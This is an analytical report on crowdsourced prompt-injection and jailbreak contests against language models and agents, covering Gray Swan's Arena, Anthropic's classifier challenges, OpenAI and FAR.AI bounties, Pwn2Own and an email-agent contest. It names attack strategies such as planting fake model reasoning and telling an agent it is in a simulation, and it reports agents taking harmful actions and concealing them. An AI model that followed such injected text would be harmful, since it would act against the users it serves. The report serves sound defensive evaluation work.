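Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The other two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), had rates close to that of Opus. Much of Gemini's high rate came from the screenshot scenarios, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded, but its rate would have been the highest even without them.

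More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Across all models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak (−0.31), and with so few models it could easily be due to chance. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, which fits the 2025 results.

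### How a 0.5% rate allows 13 breaks in 37 scenarios

Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. At a 0.5% success rate, roughly 60 succeeded, more than enough to break each of 13 scenarios at least once.

Entrants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios, which is surprisingly few given the overall success rate of 0.5% per attempt. If attempts were spread evenly, each scenario got about 324. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one break in a given scenario would have been 1 − 0.995^324, or 80%, and entrants would have broken about 30 scenarios. The weakness was therefore concentrated in certain scenarios. Again assuming an even spread, the success rate in the 13 broken scenarios must have been about 1.4%, and the chance of success in many of the others must have been very low.

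Some of the 24 unbroken scenarios may still be breakable. If each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success, 324 independent attempts will all fail about one time in five. A company that uses the model for a single purpose would want to know which of these groups its use resembles, and an average over all 37 scenarios doesn't show that.

At the other extreme, entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios. They also broke DeepSeek V3.1 in all 29 scenarios it faced. It did not face the other eight because it could not read images.

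### Why attacks on the strongest models spread furthest

After the contest, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. The results were lopsided:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
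| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on a strong model usually worked on weak ones too, but the reverse was rare. The 2025 competition had shown the same pattern, and its organisers suggested using how well an attack transfers between models as a rough measure of its strength. The pattern explains why the Arena's organisers could publish 95 attacks on Qwen with relatively little risk to the closed models.

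Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks able to overcome strong safety training exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, one that most models share. That may be right, but a simpler explanation that needs no special weakness would produce much the same table. If attacks differ in strength and models differ in how strong an attack they can withstand, any attack that beats the toughest model will also beat the others. Transfer from Opus to every other model would then be 100%, however, and the actual rates were 44–81%, which shows that some of what makes an attack work is particular to the model or a matter of luck.

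The scenarios may also have contributed to the difference. The organisers' set contained only 44 attacks on Opus, all from scenarios in which somebody had broken Opus. Those scenarios were probably easy for attackers, so other models would have been weaker in them too. Attacks on Qwen came from a much wider range of scenarios, including some in which Opus never failed. A fairer comparison would use only the scenarios in which both models failed. That would probably narrow the gap between 0% and 44%, but might not close it.

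Entrants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which would make attacks look more transferable than if people had worked on each model separately.

Some attacks worked across scenarios as well as models. The organisers looked for groups of nearly identical successful attacks and found one group of 63 that covered 21 scenarios and nine models. All of them told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented the attacker's text as the controls. The 63 attacks account for at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of those scenarios and models. A single entrant wrote all 63, and without that person the contest might not have produced its most striking evidence of a shared weakness. Three of the four other groups also came from one entrant each.

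Attackers also reused the same tricks in many different wordings. The organisers sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful was to plant text that looks like the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats a decision as already made. It worked in 4.3% of attempts, only slightly more than the next two strategies, so the ranking is not strong evidence that it works best. But people had used the same idea in the spring 2025 contest, and OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red developed an elaborate version of it during training.

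### How realistic the Arena was

Entrants saw the preceding conversation, the action they had to cause, and which tools the agent had used so far, but not the full description of every tool. This information gives them less of an advantage over a real attacker when the target is a widely used product, because the attacker can buy the product and study how it behaves. The advantage is smaller still when a coding agent works with a public repository, because anyone can see much of what the agent reads.

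Entrants did not know which model they were attacking, so unlike an attacker who does, they could not look up what had worked on it before. The organisers gave each person a different set of false names for the models, listed in alphabetical order, so that no model would get extra attention for being at the top of the list.

Limiting attacks to a single turn made the contest harder. Tests by the technology company Cisco suggest that longer conversations can make attacks much more effective. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, single messages succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4, while conversations succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 3.6% and 16.2%. Single messages worked better than conversations against three small Amazon models.

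Cisco's attackers, however, seem to have been talking to the model as users, and someone who plants text on a web page can rarely converse with the model. The closest equivalent would be to send a series of emails, or plant text in several places that the agent will visit one after another. The Arena did not test this, and the Cisco figures are only a hint that it might work.

In the tool-use scenarios, a language model often simulated the responses that a shop or a bank would have sent. The coding scenarios used real open-source projects and conversations from coding tools, and they had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5% compared with 4.8% for tool use. Dziemian and colleagues think the realism may be the reason, because authentic material more closely resembles what the models saw in safety training. If so, the artificial scenarios overstate the danger. But the coding scenarios also differ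 in subject matter and in the actions they require, so the comparison is weak evidence that realism lowers the success rate.

The effect of switching reasoning off for most models is harder to assess. It can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, because Gemini kept its reasoning on, as did Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. In other tests, the effect of reasoning has ranged from large to negligible. Cisco found that reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%. In the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly, and extra reasoning time did almost nothing for o3-mini. Some of the Arena's rates would probably fall with reasoning on, but finding out how much for a given model would require testing it.

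The organisers also asked developers to turn off any filters they place around their models to catch attacks. This made sense for comparing models, but customers often get the model and the filters together. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports on a test in which attacks on the newer Claude Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.7% of the time. With additional safeguards on, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. Anthropic ran the test on its own product, and the attackers may not have had much chance to adapt to the safeguards.

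### Whether the rates are an upper bound

The success rates published by Dziemian and colleagues are much too low to be a limit on what an attacker could do to these models in one turn. Their claim that the rates are an upper bound for single-turn attacks is true only in the narrow sense that the same people, with the same number of attempts but less information, would almost certainly have succeeded less often.

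The 0.5% attack success rate for Opus is an average over every attempt, including first drafts, guesses and beginners' attempts, so it is better understood as a measure of how hard a working attack is to find. A real attacker can discard failed drafts in private and send victims only the version that works. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, the Claude and GPT models failed again at least half the time. A finished attack on Opus therefore has a success rate nearer 50% than 0.5%, provided it suits the victim's situation.

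The concealment rule lowered the published rates further. When Opus took the harmful action, its reply passed the second judge only about 24% of the time, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. Many attackers would be content with the action alone. For example, someone who tricks an agent into sending money does not need the agent to conceal the transfer.

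Success in the same scenarios also depends on how good the attacker is. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, compared attackers in OpenAI's replica of the Arena. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the human attacks when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did considerably better when it could try its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did best. The large margin over the human attacks suggests that entrants' success was not an upper limit.

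The gap between GPT-Red's 84% and people's 13% should be interpreted with care. Wallace and colleagues describe the human figure as an average success rate, so it probably does not mean that the whole crowd broke GPT-5.1 in only 13% of the scenarios. Entrants broke even Opus, the hardest target, in 35% of the scenarios. GPT-Red also had a testing tool that entrants lacked, which could return feedback from AI judges and the probabilities the target assigned to each word. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. These caveats do not make the upper bound valid, because a determined attacker could build similar tools for any model whose weights are public.

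A success rate also applies only to the attacks tested, and a model that resists old attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. When Wallace and colleagues ran the Arena's 2025 human attacks on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red, all of them failed. GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts when it could write new attacks for the same scenarios. On another set of Gray Swan attacks, The Space Lab reports a 20% chance that GPT-5.6 Sol fails at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 5.

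Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute success rates as a measure of security in real use, because entrants spread their effort unevenly over models and scenarios. The ranking of the models is more reliable. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate, and replaying the attacks gave a broadly similar ranking. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was clearly the weakest in the contest but not in the replay, where 45% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

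### The October 2026 challenge

Gray Swan repeated the Arena several times in 2026 and then launched a larger contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, on October 20. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided $300,000 in prize money, more than seven times the amount for the 2025 Arena. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until November 2.

The main change was that entrants attacked the production harnesses that connect models to their tools. The model's developer or another company writes this software, and its details can matter as much as the model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an example from the company's own harness. Engineers added a short policy to the agent's standing instructions, telling it to treat anything it retrieved as data and to ignore any instructions found there. They tried one standard attack on 11 models, with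 and without the policy. On one of their two tests, the attack's success rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1% for the model Inkling 1T, and from 32.5% to 5.2% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The attack never changed, so attackers who could study the policy and adapt to it would probably succeed more often. But the result shows that testing a model in one harness can be misleading if the model is used in another.

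Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on the public platform has its guardrails on, and that Gray Swan uses unguarded models only in private contests, where it vets participants and has them sign confidentiality agreements. The environments are still simulated. Gray Swan and outside testers first try to break out of them, and the company watches during each contest for signs that an agent has escaped. A person must also stay in charge of each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

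These changes make attacks harder to set up. According to Fredrikson, configuring the environments and planting the attacks now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are able and willing to take part. A low success rate could therefore mean that the agents have become safer or that fewer capable people were attacking them.

Gray Swan seems to have published no results from the contest by early December 2026. On December 1, it launched a public tracker of AI hazards that includes a test for indirect prompt injection, drawing on its earlier work with developers (Gray Swan, 2026). When the October results appear, their attack success rates will not be directly comparable with the 0.5% to 8.5% of the 2025 Arena, because the models, harnesses, filters and scenarios have all changed. To separate the effects of these changes, Gray Swan would have to rerun the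 winning attacks on the same models with the filters off, or in the plain harness of the earlier contest.

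## Prizes for breaking one named system

Gray Swan hides the names of its target models so that it can compare them fairly. Other organisers name a single system and offer money to anyone who can break it. Entrants cannot switch to an easier model, so if they all fail, that should be stronger evidence that the system is secure. How much stronger depends on the rules, who enters and what feedback they get.

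### Anthropic's two tests of the same defence

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to block jailbreaks that would get its model Claude to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are language models that read what the user sends and what Claude writes, and stop the exchange if either looks harmful. To train them, Anthropic wrote lists of permitted subjects, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden ones, such as recipes for mustard gas, and had a model generate example conversations from the lists.

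*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a private test of a prototype in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Entrants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions.

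In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration that challenged people to get its AI system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants or teams did in the last two and shared $55,000.

| | Private test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, from 405 invited | 339, open to anyone |
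| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours over one week |
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | A verdict from an automated grader on each submission |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

Anthropic usually gives the private test's effort as "over 3,000 hours", the low end of its estimated range. The count of 339 people may leave out those who tried but never passed the first question, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing it.

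Total effort was somewhat lower in the demonstration, so effort cannot explain why it produced winners. The difference between the systems is a more likely explanation. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it much harder to break but unusable as a product. Anthropic then developed a version that needed less compute and refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than Claude did without classifiers. The demonstration seems to have used this version or something close to it.

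Anthropic's automated tests had suggested that the cheaper design was no weaker. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the private test's attacks, fewer succeeded against the improved classifiers than against the prototype, but nobody had written those attacks to beat the improved classifiers.

Feedback probably mattered too, because an entrant in the demonstration could change an attack, submit it, and find out whether the answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could learn this only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

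The number of questions is a smaller factor. If a jailbreak had an independent 80% chance of succeeding on each question, it would succeed on every question 11% of the time with ten questions and 17% of the time with eight. The choice of questions may have mattered more. In the private test, the easiest question was jailbroken in over 30 reports and the hardest in only four.

The rules also make the two results look further apart than they are. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that two of the four winners in the demonstration used several different jailbreaks. The private test required a single jailbreak that worked on every question. By that standard, nobody succeeded in the private test and one participant did in the demonstration, or two counting a borderline case in which the participant had to adapt the jailbreak for some questions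 and feed in parts of one answer.

A difference of one universal jailbreak could easily be luck. If people find one every 3,700 hours on average, they have about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. These two results are not strong evidence that the cheaper system was easier to break, though it may well have been.

The private test's result of zero also depended on which reports Anthropic counted. The method in one report appeared to get every question answered, but it relied on an implementation error that let through up to 128 tokens, or word fragments, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic excluded the report because the classifier itself had worked, though the error would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

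### Whether partial jailbreaks matter

Software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter goal because they were mainly worried about novices. A novice trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so an unreliable jailbreak has limited use. In their simplified model, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers for all the steps of a ten-step process.

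That model assumes the steps are independent and the attacker has no other source of help. Someone who can get nine steps from a textbook or a less guarded AI model needs a jailbreak for only one. So Willison's objection is strongest for attackers who already know a lot.

Partial successes were common in the private test. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard, and Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial results. Many of these results were less serious than they looked. Entrants often reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got the model to write so much that it picked up points through sheer length. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the attacks on a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded, probably because so many no longer asked for anything dangerous. No report answered more than five questions in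 as much detail as an unguarded model would have.

In later bounty rounds, Anthropic counted partial jailbreaks as well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions at the half-detail standard. Entrants found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the older type of classifier, and two in 226,000 queries against a newer type that reads each answer together with the question. The rate for the newer type is about half that for the older one, but with so few finds, a gap at least that large would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if the two were equally secure.

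Next, Anthropic tested a two-stage design that needed less compute. In 569,000 queries, bounty hunters found five high-risk vulnerabilities but no jailbreak that got answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had missed these jailbreaks, and outsiders can rarely check for such misses when a contest ends without a winner. Cunningham and colleagues also report that more than 1,700 hours of red teaming produced no universal jailbreak of their final system, but that testing may also have missed one.

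### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI has offered money for universal jailbreaks in biology since at least 2025. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, each in a fresh conversation and without setting off moderation. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000. Applications closed on September 15, and testing began the next day.

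OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) still offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, but it had only five questions. Applications opened in April, and testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned this round into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme began with GPT-5.6 and also covers later models, which suits a product that changes every few months.

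OpenAI seems to have published no outcome for any of these rounds, and entrants sign a confidentiality agreement that covers their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. The public therefore doesn't know how many people have tried or whether anyone has claimed the reward. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had claimed the old one, because somebody had and it wanted more findings, or because it considers a flaw in a more capable model more dangerous.

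In any case, the rules would limit what a null result could show. Entrants must find one prompt that works from a clean chat, which seems to rule out attacks that build up over a long conversation. Entrants in Anthropic's contest could use such attacks, and many did.

OpenAI pays more for the worst flaws in its ordinary software. Since November 2026 it has offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical flaw, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

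### What it costs to search for a jailbreak

An evaluator can also estimate the cost of breaking a system without offering a prize, by searching for a way to break it and adding up the spending. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the non-profit research group FAR.AI did this for four leading models in July 2026.

FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer assembled another 500. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, and then on the full set of 72. A combination counted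 as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts, which depend heavily on how FAR.AI calculates them. For cyberattack requests on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24. The technical report also estimates the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable: $206 if the attacker screens candidates quickly first, and $954 if the attacker tests every one in full. All these figures assume the attacker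 has FAR.AI's tools. The announcement describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,200 is FAR.AI's estimate of the cost of finding one successful attempt, not the amount it spent. When 1,000 random attempts all fail, a standard statistical upper bound on the success rate is about three in 1,000, and FAR.AI calculated the cost of finding one success at that rate. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro get the same $14,200 for biology, where the random search found nothing in either model. The figure therefore depends on the length of the search, and a longer search that still found nothing would have raised it for all four models.

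It is also not a minimum cost for attackers in general, because a better method could be cheaper. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says this was deliberately not the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Adapting attacks to a defense can make them far more effective, as it did against Meta's SecAlign. A search limited to public techniques can show that a model is at least this easy to break, but it can't rule out easier ways to break it.

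Skill can help an attacker a lot even without adaptation. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert red teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. All 500 of the expert's combinations failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better evidence that those two models are robust than the failure of the random search.

FAR.AI's automated judges also missed about 24% of the successful responses in a sample that people had checked. If the misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The true counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably higher, and a jailbreak of the other two models could have gone unnoticed.

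Someone has since found a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the leaderboard's researchers. The jailbreak shows how little protection the $14,200 figure implies, though it does not contradict the leaderboard, which never certified the model as secure.

### Pwn2Own and the software around the model

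In the hacking contest Pwn2Own, entrants prepare attacks on named products in advance and carry them out on stage. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys software flaws and reports them to the makers, runs the contest. A random draw sets the order, and each entrant has a limited time to make the attack work. In most categories, success means running code of the attacker's choice on the target, according to the security company Penligent.

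Pwn2Own added an AI category in Berlin in May 2025. Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, recalls that some attacks on software from the chip maker NVIDIA worked that year, some failed, and others worked but used flaws that were already known, which the contest calls collisions. Trend Micro reports that one of the flaws found in the AI category was a use-after-free error, in which a program goes on using memory it has already given up. Programmers have been making this mistake for decades, and it is unrelated to how a language model behaves.

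For May 2026 the organisers split AI into four categories. The daily results published by Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, give these totals:

| Category | Attempts | New flaws only | Some or all flaws already known | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Software for running models locally | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| NVIDIA products | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI databases | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

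Entrants therefore broke the target in 23 of 26 attempts. They earned about $496,000 for these attempts, out of the $1,298,250 that Childs reports for the whole event, which also covered products such as browsers and servers.

Pwn2Own's 88% success rate is hardly comparable with the Arena's 0.5% to 8.5%. Arena entrants submitted guesses, while people usually register for Pwn2Own only once they have a working attack, so its results leave out those who spent months on a product and found nothing. The 2026 event also ran out of places, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days*, so its results also leave out some people with working attacks.

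A failed attack on stage is equally weak evidence that a product is secure. One entrant could not get an attack on OpenAI's coding agent Codex to work in time on the first day, but another team broke Codex that same day, and two more did later. The entrant who failed broke a different coding agent, Cursor, on the second day.

All three attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code worked on stage but relied at least partly on known flaws. If separate teams keep finding the same flaws, there may be few easy ones left, but at least some of the known flaws were present in the version on stage.

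The types of flaw listed in the results are familiar from ordinary software. They include an overly permissive list of allowed actions, a failure to check file paths, and the injection of commands into a program. The results list no type for several of the coding agents. Makers have 90 days to repair a flaw before the organisers publish the details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*.

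The coding agents are the least clear case, because an attack on one may have to pass through the model. The rules in Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, for the contest held that October, require the agent to encounter something the attacker controls, such as a web page or a code repository, during a common task. An indirect prompt injection reaches an agent the same way. The rules exclude jailbreaks that do not cross a security boundary, so misleading the model is not enough to win. But an entrant could presumably win by misleading the model and then using a software flaw to escape the agent's restrictions.

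Pwn2Own reveals flaws in the software that runs a model, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak bounties are not designed to find. Even if a company's model resisted every prompt injection, an attacker could still take control of the company's machines through such a flaw.

### How to read a contest that nobody wins

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address, posted it on the forum Hacker News, and invited people to make the agent reveal the contents of a secret file. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of instructions telling it to protect the file and not to act on commands in emails. A security company put up a bounty. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that 1,600 senders wrote 4,000 emails in the first three days. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison,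 2026) gives a final count of about 2,000 people and 6,000 attempts, none of which revealed the secret.

Suppose each attempt independently had the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all 6,000 would fail is (1 − *p*)^6000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.05%. So with 95% confidence, the success rate is at most about one in 2,000. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives approximately the same bound, and FAR.AI's allowance of three in 1,000 comes from this rule.

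Attackers can automate their emails, and at a success rate of one in 2,000, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9995^10,000, or more than 99%. The contest's results are also consistent with a *p* of zero, in which case 10,000 more attempts would all fail. Even with the favourable assumption that attempts are independent, 6,000 failures are not enough to tell whether the assistant is immune to these attacks or a persistent attacker would almost certainly break it.

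The assumption is also wrong because people tended to send the same few kinds of email, such as fake emergencies, fake audits and messages from a supposed administrator. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If the first of these had no chance, the other 19 probably had none either. If the 6,000 emails contained only 50 distinct ideas, the upper bound on the chance of success would be about 6% for each new idea instead of 0.05% for each email.

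The agent's behavior also changed during the contest. After a few hundred attacks it began to skip emails that resembled earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Later entrants were therefore attacking an agent with good reason to expect attacks, while an ordinary assistant might receive one malicious email among hundreds of real ones. If only the first 500 attempts are a fair test of ordinary use, the bound rises to 0.6%, and that still assumes the attempts were independent.

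Most people made a single attempt, and the agent did not reply to every email, so few entrants could learn from a refusal and try again. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. The bound calculated from the 6,000 attempts does not cover such an attacker, because it applies only to more attempts of the same kind. The result impressed Willison, but he still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

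The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena suggests how much better conditions can help attackers. Attacks there succeeded 0.5% of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, a rate that would have produced about 30 successes in 6,000 attempts. Opus 4.6 may be more resistant, but Arena entrants also had better information and feedback, and their targets had not been under attack for days.

How much a null result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a flaw was to begin with and how likely the contest was to find it. Jailbreaks are likely to begin with. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said that every leading model the institute had tested could be jailbroken, although the time needed rose for some from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. If a new system has a 90% chance of containing a universal jailbreak that a capable attacker could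 find, and a contest has an 80% chance of finding it if it exists, then a contest with no winner lowers the 90% to 64%. If the contest had only a 30% chance of finding it, the figure falls only to 86%.

These inputs are guesses, but an organiser can partly measure the second. Irarrázaval would now add weaker models to find out where attacks begin to work. If a crowd breaks an older model within hours but can't break the new one in a month, that is good evidence that the new model is harder to break. If the crowd breaks neither, the organiser has learned mainly that it was too weak to test the new model.

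## Who takes part and what becomes of the findings

Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a few skilled entrants had an outsized influence on the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Four different people each wrote one of the contest's five groups of near-identical attacks. Nine people wrote the fifth, which covered only three scenarios. The four single-author groups contain just 98 of the contest's 8,648 successes, so their authors contributed more through the range of scenarios they covered than through the number of successes.

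Results were uneven in other contests too. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that 163 teams registered for a contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, and 35 of them broke at least one defence. Some of the other 128 may have entered only to write defences, or may never have taken part.

If only three people could find a particular attack and each has a 30% chance of entering, the contest will miss that attack about a third of the time, and a thousand extra beginners will barely change that. Such people are also hard to identify in advance. A rule that admitted only security professionals would have excluded the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform, who Kahn reports was a lawyer from Melbourne. Anthropic asked applicants for its private jailbreak test about their experience, and Sharma and colleagues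 report that most of those it invited had jailbroken models before. That probably raised the average standard.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Fredrikson, said in October 2026 that the technical skill needed to attack agents has shrunk the pool of entrants. The company's Discord channel still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson says the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people engaged. The Arena drew about a quarter as many people as the spring 2025 contest, which fits this account. But the Arena was also shorter and its prize pool was three-quarters smaller, so the drop is weak evidence that the skill required kept people from entering.

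Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of practice. Some of the researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) became interested in the subject by entering a contest.

### Why hunters join and what puts them off

The best survey evidence comes from people who hunt for flaws in ordinary software. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. From the ratings they calculated a worth for each factor, so that the chance of a hunter putting a factor of worth *a* above one of worth *b* is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

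Hunters valued money above learning, enjoyment and reputation as a benefit of hunting, with worths of 0.191, 0.170, 0.140 and 0.048 respectively. At these values, a hunter would rank money above reputation about 80% of the time, but above learning only 53% of the time. Contest organisers who rely on fame to attract people may be overestimating its appeal, though hunters may also be more willing to admit wanting money than admiration.

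Hunters choosing between programmes care most about scope, meaning what they may attack and which flaws count, and rank it ahead of pay. Most interviewees wanted a wide scope because a larger target should contain more flaws. Their biggest complaint was slow or missing replies, followed by disputes over how serious a flaw was or whether it was new.

The survey provides less evidence about why people leave. Akgul and colleagues first asked about this separately, then merged the answers with general complaints because the two overlapped so much, and they did not track departures. Organisers also cannot see some effects of bad treatment. Two interviewees said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument over scope, and another said that frustration makes exploiting a flaw more tempting.

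Language models have made it harder for organisers to reply promptly to reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, closed its bounty in January 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, the number of reports doubled in 2025 while the share that proved real fell from over 15% to under 5%, so the reports probably revealed fewer real flaws in total. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. Organisers who receive so many invalid or duplicate reports will take longer to answer everyone, including the few people they most need to keep.

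### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Grading disputes are worse when the target is a language model, because a model that sometimes gives a bad answer may be working as its makers expected. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty that the Allen Institute for AI put on its open model OLMo at the DEF CON hacking convention in August 2024. Over two days, 495 people filed 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 pool.

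The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. To provide claims to test against, they wrote a model card, a public description of what the model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious. An on-site panel then judged whether each report was significant, well supported and inconsistent with the card.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the hacker had shown one prompt that produced a harmful answer and the panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure. Suppose a model card states that a filter misses no more than 1% of harmful requests. One miss is consistent with that claim, but three or more misses in 50 requests chosen without knowing the outcome would be good evidence against it, because that would happen only about 1.4% of the time if the claim were true. The software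 logged every prompt, so people could not submit only the ones that worked.

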